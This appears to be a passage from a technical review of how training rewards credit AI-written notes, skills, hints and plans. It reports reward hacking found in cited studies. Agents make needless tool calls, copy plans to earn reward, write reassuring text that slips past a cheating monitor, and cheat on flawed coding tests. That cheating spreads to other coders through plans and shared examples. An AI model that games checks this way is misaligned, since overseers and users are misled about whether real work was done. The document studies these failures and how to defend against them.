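Jia and colleagues compared two sources of credit in training: logs of which notes the executor retrieved and cited, and tests of whether it needed them. After each session, a program quizzes the frozen answering model, which must cite the notes it used. The program then deletes one cited note, searches again and repeats the question. If the first answer was right, a note earns

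$$u = 0.3\,[\text{retrieved}] + 0.3\,[\text{cited}] + 0.4\,[\text{answer becomes wrong without it}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the first answer was wrong and deleting a cited note corrects it, the note gets −1.

Deleting one passage is informative only if no other passage answers the question. On ordinary LoCoMo benchmark questions, removing the source passage raised the share of wrong answers only from 1.3% to 5.2%, because other passages contained the same fact. Measuring an effect that small would take about 340 repetitions. The researchers therefore generated their own questions. They kept a question only if the model failed without the conversation, succeeded with the source passage alone, and failed with the rest of the conversation. In a retest without the source passage, 98.7% of the answers were wrong.

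Deleting a note made the answer wrong in 68% of cases, a weaker effect than deleting a passage had. In most of the other cases, another note covered the same fact, as in the example of the two mug notes. The formula gives such a note 0.6, so a duplicate loses some but not all of its credit.

| Training signal | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Plus credit from observation | 70.2% | 72.5% |
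| Plus credit from deletion | 77.5% | 79.0% |

The first step combines several changes, including a trained model that scores every decision and a penalty for missing facts. The second step changes only the use of deletions, so it much better isolates their effect. The researchers also tried giving the extra 0.4 to randomly chosen cited notes, with the same total number of bonuses. Accuracy on LoCoMo was then 70.5%, about the same as with observation alone, so the benefit came from knowing which notes mattered. Citations alone can't show this, because about a third of the cited notes made no difference when deleted.

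Three training runs on LoCoMo took 1.6 million API calls and cost about $1,100, but deletion tests covered only about 15% of the note-taker's decisions. The tests covered none of its decisions to write nothing, so the trained model had to score those.

An edited note keeps its old versions, and each edit inherits the credit of the whole note, so a useless addition to a valuable note gets full credit. Tang and colleagues' subtraction addresses this problem. The inherited credit may have encouraged the note-taker to keep adding to existing notes, which averaged 6.1 versions each, compared with 1.4 for the model it first learned from. But when the researchers divided the credit or gave it only to the cited version, the notes still had more than five versions and accuracy held up, so adding to notes seems to have been useful in itself.

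### Which stage failed

In the earlier example of a user with two dogs, suppose the agent remembers Buddy but not Scout. The writer may have left Scout out, described him too vaguely or kept an outdated note. The search may have missed a good note, or the answering model may have misread it. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues against training on final answers alone because a wrong answer looks the same in all of these cases. If the writer and the answering model train together, improvements in the answering model can also hide that the writer has become worse.

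Their method, released in October 2026, trains only the writer and freezes the answering model and the judge. It divides conversations into chunks of about ten turns and asks two kinds of questions. Some test facts that were new in a single chunk. Others need facts from several chunks, and the judge decides how much of each chunk's evidence the answer recovered. The score for chunk $t$ is

$$s_t = p_t + 2\,o_t - 0.3\,g_t$$

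where $p_t$ is the average score on the chunk's own questions, $o_t$ is the average share of its evidence recovered in the wider questions, and $g_t$ is a penalty for adding too much text. Some of the chunk's own questions check that the writer did not store greetings or generic advice. GRPO then compares rollouts separately at each chunk, so one rollout can gain credit for chunk 2 and lose it for chunk 4.

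This narrows down where a problem appeared but doesn't fully identify its cause. The exam comes after the writer has processed up to five chunks. If the writer records Scout in chunk 2 and overwrites that record in chunk 4, the wrong answers count against chunk 2 rather than chunk 4. A search that misses a well-written note also counts against the writer. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a fact doesn't prove that a particular write caused the answer.

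Across four memory systems, the trained writer averaged 55.5%, compared with 47.7% for the model it started from and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5 in the same role. Training also included a stage of learning from a larger model, and the researchers ran no controlled ablations, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from dividing credit.

### Separate credit for separate decisions

Choosing a skill and carrying out the task are different decisions, but an outcome reward gives both the same credit. *SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, August 2026) examined 12,800 rollouts from an agent trained with such a reward. The words naming the chosen skill made up a median of 0.14% of the text. About two in five of those words received a negative advantage because the agent chose the right skill and then failed the task. Among rollouts of the same task, the success rate was 11.2 percentage points higher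 for those that read the right skill.

As argued earlier, much of this wrong credit is noise. If choosing the right skill raises the success rate, that choice still gets more credit on average. This is true even when the choice is usually penalized, because GRPO gives a rare success an advantage much larger than the penalty for each failure. But the signal is weak, and it weakens further as rollouts get longer.

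SkillGate calculates separate advantages for choosing a skill and carrying out the task. The task's outcome affects only the text that carries it out, while the skill's name gets credit only for the choice. A choice earns 1 if the agent read only the right skill, and 0 otherwise. SkillGate then subtracts the average over all the choices in the group. Suppose one rollout reads only the right skill, a second reads a misleading one, a third reads the right skill and another, and a fourth reads nothing. The choices earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their advantages are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, whether or not the rollouts succeeded. SkillGate also gives the few words that make up the choice more weight so that the longer text doesn't outweigh them.

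With 16 skills to choose from, a 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 53.2% of trials after this training, compared with 47.0% after the same amount of training on outcomes alone. The difference is about 24 of 385 trials. The agent given this training also opened misleading skills a third as often as the one trained on outcomes alone. Each method had only one training run.

SkillGate depends on knowing the right skill for each task in advance. Li and colleagues had a skill written for each task and verified that it worked. In a library of generated skills, nobody knows which skill is right for a task, and finding out is the original credit problem. SkillGate's choice credit also can't detect a bad skill, because reading the designated skill earns a credit of 1 even if its instructions cause the failure.

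CHIME, a method from September 2026, assigns each failure to either the planner or the executor. Plan C in the first table named the right room, but the executor fumbled the last step, so the failure would be the executor's and the planner should not lose credit for it. Plan D sent the executor to the wrong room, so that failure would be the planner's. Many failures can't be attributed to only one of them, though. A vague plan may be enough for a strong executor but not for a weak one, so whether the plan is at fault can depend on which executor uses it.

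## Artifacts that succeed by giving the answer away

Suppose an agent in a household simulator delivers a clean mug in 60% of its attempts, and a note with the mug's exact location raises this to 95%. The note scores well on both success rate and uplift, which is 35 points. It also passes every use gate, because the agent opens it and walks straight to the right cupboard. But the note is a case of leakage, because it contains the answer instead of guidance for finding it.

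Leakage is a failure only for some uses of the note. If the note is a memory of this house, it should contain the location. If it is a skill file for other houses, the location will be useless there or send the agent to the wrong cupboard. If it is a hint for training the agent to search, the agent gets no practice at searching and may do no better once the hint is removed.

### Tutors that tell the answer

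An ordinary outcome reward can train a generator to give the answer away. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a frozen student, Llama-3.1-8B, on math problems. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the conversation still in its context. The tutor's reward was the student's share of correct answers, minus a penalty if model judges found that the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful. The table shows results on 500 new problems.

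| Tutor | Rise in student's success (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training on the outcome alone roughly tripled both the student's improvement and the rate of leakage. Some tutors gave the solution away in fragments, such as asking for 2 + 3, even when their instructions forbade it. The leakage penalty works against the rest of the reward, so its size needs tuning. A larger penalty didn't always reduce leakage, which was 10.6% with a penalty of 0.75 and 18.4% with a penalty of 1.

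### Measuring reliance on a hint

A finer measure of leakage is how much a correct solution depends on the hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) uses such a measure to train a model that writes hints for math problems. A second model, the solver, is also being trained and will have to work without hints afterward. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, which leaves GRPO with no signal, the hint writer sees a failed attempt and the reference solution, then writes four hints. The solver makes eight attempts with each hint and trains on those made with the best-scoring hint.

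For a correct solution $\tau$ to question $q$ with hint $h$, the hint reliance is

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the solver writes that solution. If the solver would have been equally likely to write it without the hint, the reliance is zero. A suggestion to try factoring should lead to low reliance, because the solver might have thought of it anyway. A hint that contains the finished factorization does the work for the solver and should lead to high reliance.

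Xia and colleagues prove that the average reliance of correct solutions has two parts:

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint. The first part grows with the ratio $p_h/p$, so a hint that raises success from 2% to 50% has a reliance of at least log 25, or about 3.2, however well it teaches. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the correct solutions written with the hint differ from those the solver would write alone. If two hints raise success on a problem equally, their reliance can differ only in this second part.

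The divergence is never negative, so $p \ge p_h e^{-\rho_c}$. Low reliance therefore guarantees that the solver already had some chance of succeeding without the hint. But the bound describes the solver before the update, so it doesn't show how much the solver will learn.

The reward for a hint is

$$R = \big[1 - \hat{p}_h^{\,8} - (1-\hat{p}_h)^8\big]\; e^{-\max(\hat{\rho},\,0)/0.3}$$

where $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded and $\hat{\rho}$ is the average reliance per token. The first factor is the probability that eight attempts include both successes and failures. It is zero if every attempt succeeds, so a hint that makes the problem trivial earns nothing. The second factor shrinks as reliance grows. Suppose one hint leads to four successes with a reliance of 0.3, and another leads to one success with a reliance of 0.03. They earn 0.37 and 0.59, so the hint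 with fewer successes gets the higher reward. A hint that reveals the answer or a key intermediate result is supposed to get −0.2.

The next table gives the solver's average accuracy on six sets of math problems, without hints.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints, no reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Hints with the reliance penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

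Both versions with hints ban leaked answers, so the last row shows the benefit of also discouraging subtler reliance on the hints. The gains of 0.9 and 1.5 points are small, and they are less certain because the researchers reported the most accurate checkpoint from each run. Each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model.

The penalty changed the hints. For a problem about a moving line segment, the full method produced an 18-word hint suggesting that the solver introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and the solver succeeded in 13% of attempts. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up most of the algebra, and the solver succeeded in 38% of attempts.

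Averaging over tokens can hide a leaked answer, though. If a leak makes one token in a 700-token solution 1,000 times as likely, the average reliance rises by only 0.01 and the reward falls by about 3%. In another example, the full method's hint for finding a diagonal of a trapezoid mentions "a result just above 25", and the correct answer is 25. The ban on leaked answers evidently missed this hint too. The leak helped the solver little, and it still succeeded in only 13% of attempts.

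### Will the artifact be there after deployment?

The reliance penalty discourages the behavior that a use gate rewards. Xia and colleagues found that introducing hints with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the solver to write "Given the hint", which raised its reliance. They therefore dropped the introductory phrase. Under a use gate, "Given the hint" would count as evidence that the solver had used the hint.

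Rewarding the executor for using the artifact may make sense if the artifact will be present when the system is deployed, since the executor can then safely depend on it. Otherwise, any success that depends on the artifact will disappear at deployment.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (October 2026) compares two kinds of help from a teacher model in training a 9-billion-parameter coding agent. In one version, the teacher's hints included specific code changes. These hints raised success during training and shortened the agent's attempts by 40.8%, which the researchers attribute to the agent skipping steps such as locating the faulty code. In the other version, the teacher explained when and why a repair strategy works, without naming any files or code. The researchers then tested both agents without help on three sets of software repair tasks. The first agent averaged 32.7%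 and the second 38.3%. An agent trained without help averaged 35.3%, although it had twice as many training attempts.

The full method also developed tools and automatic reminders that stay with the agent after deployment. Removing them lowered its success rates by 4.7 to 7.7 points. Depending on them does no harm as long as they remain in place. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

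If a planner sees the reference solution in training, it can learn to copy the answer into its plans. After deployment it will still write plans, but it will have no answer to copy. A planner that never sees the solution can reveal only what it works out for itself, which it can also do after deployment. Withholding the solution is therefore a simple defense, but it isn't available to methods that rely on the solution to write hints for problems the model can't solve.

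### Explanations that make sense without the answer

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, June 2025) gives a 7-billion-parameter teacher model the solution to a question and trains it to write an explanation that connects the two. The training discourages the teacher from simply repeating the solution. Other models then train on these explanations and have to solve new problems alone.

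The reward comes from a frozen student model and has two parts:

$$R = S - 3K$$

$S$ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. $K$ compares the teacher's and the student's predictions for each token of the explanation, when the teacher is given the solution and the student is given only the question. A sudden jump to the answer is likely under the teacher's predictions but unlikely under the student's, so it increases $K$. Unlike hint reliance, which measures how much a solution depends on the hint, $K$ measures how much the explanation depends on the solution.

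Both parts also include a small extra term for the worst single token, so that one bad step in a long explanation isn't completely averaged out. A similar term might help hint reliance detect short leaks.

Without $K$, the teacher learned to copy the solution into the explanation. Copying raises $S$ because language models tend to repeat text they have just read. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 explanations from each version of the teacher, then averaged its accuracy on two math benchmarks and one science benchmark.

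| Training for the student | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without $K$ | 34.1% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 46.6% |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without the worst-token terms | 47.4% |
| Explanations from a teacher trained with the full reward | 49.5% |

The copied solutions left the student worse than it was before training. One of the math benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single problem there moves the average by 1.1 points. The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is weak evidence, but the 15.4-point drop without $K$ is far too large to be explained by a few problems.

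A penalty on surprising text can also penalize the step the student most needs to learn, which may be one it would never have produced itself. Xia and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they strengthened their reliance penalty, as the hints then left more problems on which every attempt failed.

### Testing on other tasks

A more general defense is to test an artifact on tasks that played no part in writing it. The mug's location in one house doesn't help in another, so a skill that contains only that location will have no uplift there. Skill-α applies a version of this defense by testing each edit on a related task, whereas TraceLift includes leakage in the criteria for its quality score.

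In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (September 2026), Piao, Wang and Chen measured how much of a skill's benefit carries over to new tasks. They ran six methods of writing skills on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-Coder-480B throughout. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 raised success on the training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 of those 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 did worse than no skill.

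The skills that transferred badly often contained details of particular training tasks, such as column names and output files. One edit changed an instruction to create a summary file when required into an instruction to always create one. Success rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 points on the new ones.

A fair test needs control runs without the skill on both sets of tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent scored 15 points lower on the new tasks even with no skill, because those tasks were harder. The new sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so one task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Some skills may therefore be in the wrong group.

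Reading the skills takes less compute than running them but is less reliable. A model judge that saw only the finished skills picked the one that tested better in 108 of 126 pairs. When it judged 45 individual edits, its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on the other benchmark. A training reward for edits, such as Skill-α's, therefore still requires running the executor.

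### Why a new task may not stop leakage

Testing on other tasks removes the reward for leaking, but it doesn't necessarily penalize it. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026), Macina, Kapur and Sachan trained tutors with a stricter test than the earlier tutoring experiment used. The student has to solve a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and can see only its own side of the conversation. The tutor also gets a fixed penalty if a judge finds that it made a factual error or handed over the solution.

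The researchers removed parts of this design while training a 4-billion-parameter tutor. The gain in the table is the student's improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Version | Student's gain | Solution handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalty for errors or handing over the solution | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem instead of a variant | 0.23 | 47% |

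Without the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, yet the student gained almost as much. The researchers explain that training doesn't unlearn leakage if conversations with and without it earn the same reward on average. Each version had only one training run, but the difference in leakage is large.

Leakage rates also depend on how they are measured. These researchers found that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B tutor gave away the solution in 93% of conversations, compared with 29.3% in the study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Their later study used a different judge and also counted cases where the tutor left the student only a trivial step.

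This kind of testing takes a lot of work. Macina and colleagues had to generate and check 8,671 pairs of problems, and the student attempts the variant 16 times after every conversation. If a plan or critique was written for one particular task, there may be no other task on which it could reasonably be expected to work.

A sound but narrow artifact can also look useless if the new tasks don't call for it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) builds an agent memory from failures on 16 customer-service tasks. The researchers used 12 more tasks to decide which changes to keep and left another 86 untouched until the final test. Success on those 86 rose by 9 to 17 points, but there was no such gain where new tasks lacked the kind of failure the memory addressed. The untouched set matters because repeatedly choosing artifacts by their results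 on the same tasks would gradually fit them to those tasks.

Memory notes need a different split. A note that the user has two dogs, Buddy and Scout, is supposed to contain the answer to a question about the user's dogs, so testing it on another user's conversation makes no sense. The developer should instead give the trained writer a new conversation and test its notes with questions it hasn't seen. If the writer had the questions in advance, it could store only their answers.

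Some developers also search artifacts directly for leaked answers. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent skills, bans task-specific filenames, constants and expected outputs, and uses an agent to check for violations. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that a scan of one set of skills for database IDs and values from the hidden tests found nothing of concern. But another set contained the names of tools that the agent was supposed to discover, and the experiment couldn't separate the benefit of those names from that of the procedures. The names are useful knowledge if the agent will have the same tools after deployment, and leaked answers otherwise.

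## Satisfying the check without being useful

An artifact that leaks the answer at least raises the executor's success rate. Other artifacts can earn a reward without helping at all, because a training program can measure only signs of usefulness, such as a call to a skill or a good score from a judge. If these signs are easier to produce than real help, training can lead the model to produce them without helping, even if it has no intention to deceive.

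| Check | Empty way to pass it | Observed in training? |
|---|---|---|
| The executor called the skill | Make a call that contributes nothing | Yes, with image tools |
| The actions match the plan | Write a plan too vague to violate | No, but something similar happened with tools |
| The reasoning matches the plan's wording | Copy the plan into the reasoning | Yes |
| The executor cited the artifact | Tell the executor to announce compliance | No, follows from the incentive |
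| The advice matches a target | Give nearly the same advice every time | Yes |
| A judge approves | Write text aimed at the judge | Yes, in code |
| The executor's behavior changed | Cause a pointless detour | No, follows from the incentive |
| The task succeeded | Cheat on the test | Yes, in code |

Most of the observed cases come from single models that call tools or write code, so generators that write for a separate executor may find these loopholes at a different rate.

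### Needless calls

SAGE gives its bonus when an agent completes a task and calls a stored skill, so a useless call gets the same bonus as a decisive one. The best measurements of this incentive come from studies of agents that use image tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) further trains Mini-o3, an agent that can zoom in on parts of an image, on 1,200 questions about the spatial arrangement of objects. One version received a bonus similar to SAGE's when it used the zoom tool and answered correctly.

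| Training | Rollouts with a tool call at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Outcome plus the tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% |
| Outcome only, tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Outcome plus a reward for varied output | 3% | 62.9% |

All versions that could use the tool started out calling it in about 20% of rollouts. The bonus raised this to 100% but added only 0.7 points of accuracy over the outcome reward. On a second set of 1,200 questions, the agent trained with the bonus scored 74.5%, compared with 76.7%. Partway through training, it made about three times as many crops per question, but they covered much the same parts of the image.

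The tool was still useful for learning. The most accurate agent had almost stopped using it by the end of training, yet an agent trained the same way without the tool reached only 57.8% accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that early tool use helped the agent explore, and that the number of calls is a poor measure of this benefit.

Even a small bonus can encourage harmful tool calls. In the cropping and zooming study discussed earlier, Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. Calls then corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a reward conditioned on tool use increased the number of calls only modestly, while a reward for every call, useful or not, led to many redundant ones.

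The direct defense is to penalize surplus calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for making the tool calls in a reference solution. Extra calls raise the chance of matching one, so the method also penalizes calls beyond a budget that grows with the task's complexity. Removing the penalty's adjustable budget lowered the combined benchmark result by about nine points. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead penalizes a call if a judge model decides that a competent model could have answered without the tool. A call to a stored skill would need a different standard, because a skill can save steps even when the executor could complete the task without it.

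### Right answers from irrelevant crops

A tool call can also look relevant when its result isn't. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two visual agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V\*, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution images. GPT-4o judged that at least one of the agent's crops showed the object in question for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepEyes's crops were often too small to be informative, while Pixel-Reasoner's included a lot of unrelated content.

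These agents also see the full image, so an answer that follows an irrelevant crop isn't necessarily a guess. The crop still deserves no credit, but *FaithEyes* (2026) points out that DeepEyes's tool bonus rewarded such answers too.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether the crops affected accuracy. On V\*, DeepEyes answered 83.3% of questions correctly both with and without its zoom tool, and 83.8% when the researchers replaced every crop with one from a random part of the same image. They classified 72.8% of its rollouts as "calling without looking", meaning that the model was already almost certain before the call or that no crop contributed useful evidence. It used the tool effectively in only 7.9% of rollouts.

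Mini-o3 used its tool effectively in 45.0% of rollouts. According to Kim and colleagues, Mini-o3's original training had no explicit bonus for calls, but the two agents differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only outcomes causes needless calls, but say proving this would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

### Plans too vague to violate

No executor can violate a plan that says only to search carefully, so multiplying the outcome by use can give this plan a higher reward than a specific and more helpful one, as the earlier calculation showed. Rewarding complete adherence would also favor shorter plans, including those that omit a necessary step, because agents in experiments by Oota and colleagues carried out short plans in full much more often than long ones.

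This loophole is inferred from the incentive, but *S1-VL* (2026) reports a close parallel in a model that answers scientific questions about images. Its reward included a score for the quality of its tool calls, and a rollout with no calls scored perfectly because it contained no bad ones. The model learned never to call a tool. The researchers then changed the score to zero for no calls, full marks for one and less for each further call, and added a bonus for using any tool. The model stopped avoiding tools, but a single needless call could now earn both the full score and the bonus.

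The same repair would give a plan with no checkable steps an adherence score of zero instead of a perfect one. The generator could then add steps that any executor would take anyway, such as looking for the mug. Neither plan would earn credit under uplift, because neither raises the success rate.

### Copying and announcing

*Plan Before Search*, released in May 2026, trains an agent to divide a question into sub-questions, then search for the answer to each. The plan reward is the average word-overlap F1 between each sub-question and the reasoning at the corresponding step. A step whose reasoning is an exact copy of its sub-question gets the highest possible score.

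When the researchers used this overlap score directly as the reward, the agent began copying its plan word for word into its reasoning. Training collapsed around step 90, and the training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Training stayed stable when they instead gave full reward for any average overlap above 0.25, so that copying earned no more than a moderate overlap did.

The cap removes the extra reward for copying but doesn't penalize it. Suppose a sub-question has eight different words and the reasoning repeats all of them among $n$ words in total. The score is then

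$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 8}{8 + n}$$

which stays above 0.25 as long as $n$ is 55 or less. The agent could copy the sub-question, add 47 words about something else and still get full marks. The reward seems to have been useful all the same, since removing it lowered accuracy on questions that need several searches by 1.7 points for one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for another.

Citations are even easier to produce. If a training program searches the executor's output for a mention of the skill, the generator can start every skill by telling the executor to say that it is following the skill. This is a prediction, but in the hint experiments described earlier, introducing a hint with a stock phrase led the solver to write "Given the hint".

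*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines "tool-call hacking" as earning a high reward for tool calls and answers when the content the tools return has no effect on the agent's reasoning. The method requires a search agent to state after each search whether the results helped and, if they did, to cite them by number. A correctly formatted and consistent statement earns 1 and anything else earns −1. An agent could satisfy this check by citing every result or by calling every result unhelpful.

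The method therefore also changes the cited evidence and measures whether the agent becomes less confident that the evidence is helpful. An agent that always gives the same verdict would fail this test. But the test only measures the agent's verdict, so an agent could learn to judge evidence accurately and then ignore it. A more direct test would check whether the agent's next search or answer changes.

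### Matching the target instead of helping

When running the executor is too expensive, a developer may instead reward advice for resembling a good example. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (October 2026), Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-8B to advise a commercial agent for financial research. Each run takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar. Koyluoglu ran the agent on 1,819 training questions, once with each of four strategies, and a teacher that saw the results prepared target advice for each question. The target advice consists of a strategy, directives chosen from a set of 103, and recommended sources and tools.

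The advisor first learned to imitate the targets. Koyluoglu then tried reinforcement learning with a reward for matching them, without running the agent. In the first attempt, choosing the best strategy for a question earned 1, the worst earned 0, and the others earned something in between. The total reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the advisor came to choose the same strategy for almost every question, which was to extract figures from tables in company filings. That strategy earned an average of 0.67 on the strategy part of the reward.

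Using the strategy for every question, with no other advice, raised the share of essential criteria that the agent's answers met from 53.9% to 57.9%. If an advisor can't tell which strategy suits a question, choosing the one with the best average is sensible, but a fixed sentence in the agent's prompt could give the same advice.

In a second attempt, the advisor earned credit only for choosing the exact target strategy, and a penalty kept it close to its starting point. Its choices stayed varied. They matched the target more often on the training questions (34%, up from 25%) but not on new ones. With its advice, the agent met 58.4% of essential criteria on the public test, compared with 59.9% before reinforcement learning.

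A difference of 1.5 points between two single training runs could be chance, but another experiment suggests the same thing. Imitating the targets for nine passes instead of six raised agreement with them on validation questions from 0.384 to 0.393, but lowered the agent's result on those questions from 69.2% to 65.9%.

### Text aimed at the judge

A model judge often sets part of the reward for generated skills and reasoning. Because the judge scores text the generator wrote, the generator can learn during training to use phrases that sound careful or well supported without improving the advice.

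Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model pass without solving them, and penalized responses that a monitor flagged as cheating (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*). When the monitor was a judge model, a growing share of the cheating responses included reassuring explanations, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss those.

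Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A model can learn which arguments persuade a real monitor, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes because they have no pattern. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

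### Changing behavior without improving it

EASE includes a skill edit in its update only if the executor's actions with skills differ enough from its actions without them. Suppose an executor normally takes six actions, and a skill tells it to visit the bedroom twice before it starts. The run now has eight actions and differs from the normal one by 2/8, or 0.25. If ordinary runs differ from each other by 0.10, subtracting that leaves a measured change of 0.15, three times the 0.05 needed to pass.

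The loophole does limited harm in EASE, because the task reward still determines whether training reinforces or discourages the edit. If training directly rewarded changes in behavior, the generator could get the reward by writing detours into every skill, though this is still a prediction.

### When the plan works by cheating

A plan can also pass every check because the executor follows it, yet the success can be false. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (September 2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues studied plans that lead coding agents to cheat on tests.

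Hu and colleagues gave small open models synthetic documents about how coding tests run. They then trained the models on hard programming problems and rewarded any program that passed a standard test. The test had flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem, and the models learned to exploit them. The researchers then used two of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as planners for 13 coding models that had not received this training.

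A program counted as cheating only if it contained a known method of cheating, passed the standard test and failed a stricter one. The table shows the share of new problems on which selected coders cheated at least once when using plans from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Coder | One attempt | Repeated attempts, same plan | Repeated attempts, revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
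| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 12.9% | 17.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts give a coder more chances to cheat, which explains part of the increase. With plans from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that had not learned to cheat, no coder's cheating rate exceeded 1.0% in any setting. Gemma's plans had less effect, with rates of at most 1.2% after one attempt and 6.1% after repeated attempts with revised plans.

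Both planners had learned to cheat while writing code, and neither was rewarded for what other models did with its plans. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread through plans, but not how often a planner would learn to cheat if its reward came from a coder's results.

Cheating also spread through example programs, but whether they had more effect than plans depended on the coder. After seeing ten programs that the cheating Qwen model wrote for other problems, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, compared with 6.4% of problems when it made one attempt with that model's plans. Llama-3.3-70B never cheated after seeing the programs, but cheated on 16.0% of problems with the plans. Of the 13 coders, six cheated more often with the programs and seven with the plans. GPT-5.5, which the researchers did not test with plans, cheated in 0.4% of submissions after seeing the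 programs. A shared memory of earlier programs and their test results also spread cheating, which matters for agents that save successful code as skills.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for cheating to spread through such examples. Let $x$ be the share of passing programs that cheat, $k$ the number of examples each coder sees, $\theta_1$ the probability that a coder cheats after seeing exactly one cheating example, and $u_0$ its success rate after seeing none. When $x$ is small, about $kx$ of the coders see a cheating example, so about $kx\theta_1$ of all attempts cheat, while about $u_0$ pass honestly. The share of cheating programs in the next round is therefore approximately

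$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

and it grows if $k\theta_1$ is greater than $u_0$. With five examples and an honest success rate of 20%, cheating spreads if one bad example leads to cheating in more than 4% of attempts. At an honest success rate of 80%, the threshold is 16%. Hard problems are riskier because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheating ones. In one series of experiments on hard problems, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro became more common after the original cheating model had left, and comments that justified it became more frequent and persuasive.

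### Why uplift and adherence don't reveal it

Suppose a coder honestly solves 20% of problems without a plan. With a plan that tells it how to cheat, it passes 60% of the tests but honestly solves only 15%. The measured improvement is 40 points, but the honest solve rate fell by 5. The coder also follows the plan closely, so multiplying the improvement by adherence keeps most of the false gain.

If a plan works by cheating the outcome test, removing it lowers the pass rate. This correctly shows that the plan caused the passes, but not that it was useful. Repeating the comparison only gives a more precise estimate of the plan's effect on the pass rate. Testing on new problems doesn't help either if they use the same test program, because the cheat still works there. All of these checks rely on the outcome test to decide what counts as success.

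### Sounder tests and better-informed judges

The remedy for false success is a sounder outcome test. Hu and colleagues' strict test runs the program in isolation, without the standard test software, and compares its results with the correct ones, which blocks the three known methods of cheating. Even so, some of the Qwen models' programs passed mainly because they contained the expected answers to test cases.

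Fixing the test also worked better than penalizing cheating on a faulty one. Wong and colleagues trained some models on a test with the flaw removed and others on the flawed test with a penalty from a judge. In most runs with the judge, the model still cheated, and those models solved far fewer problems honestly.

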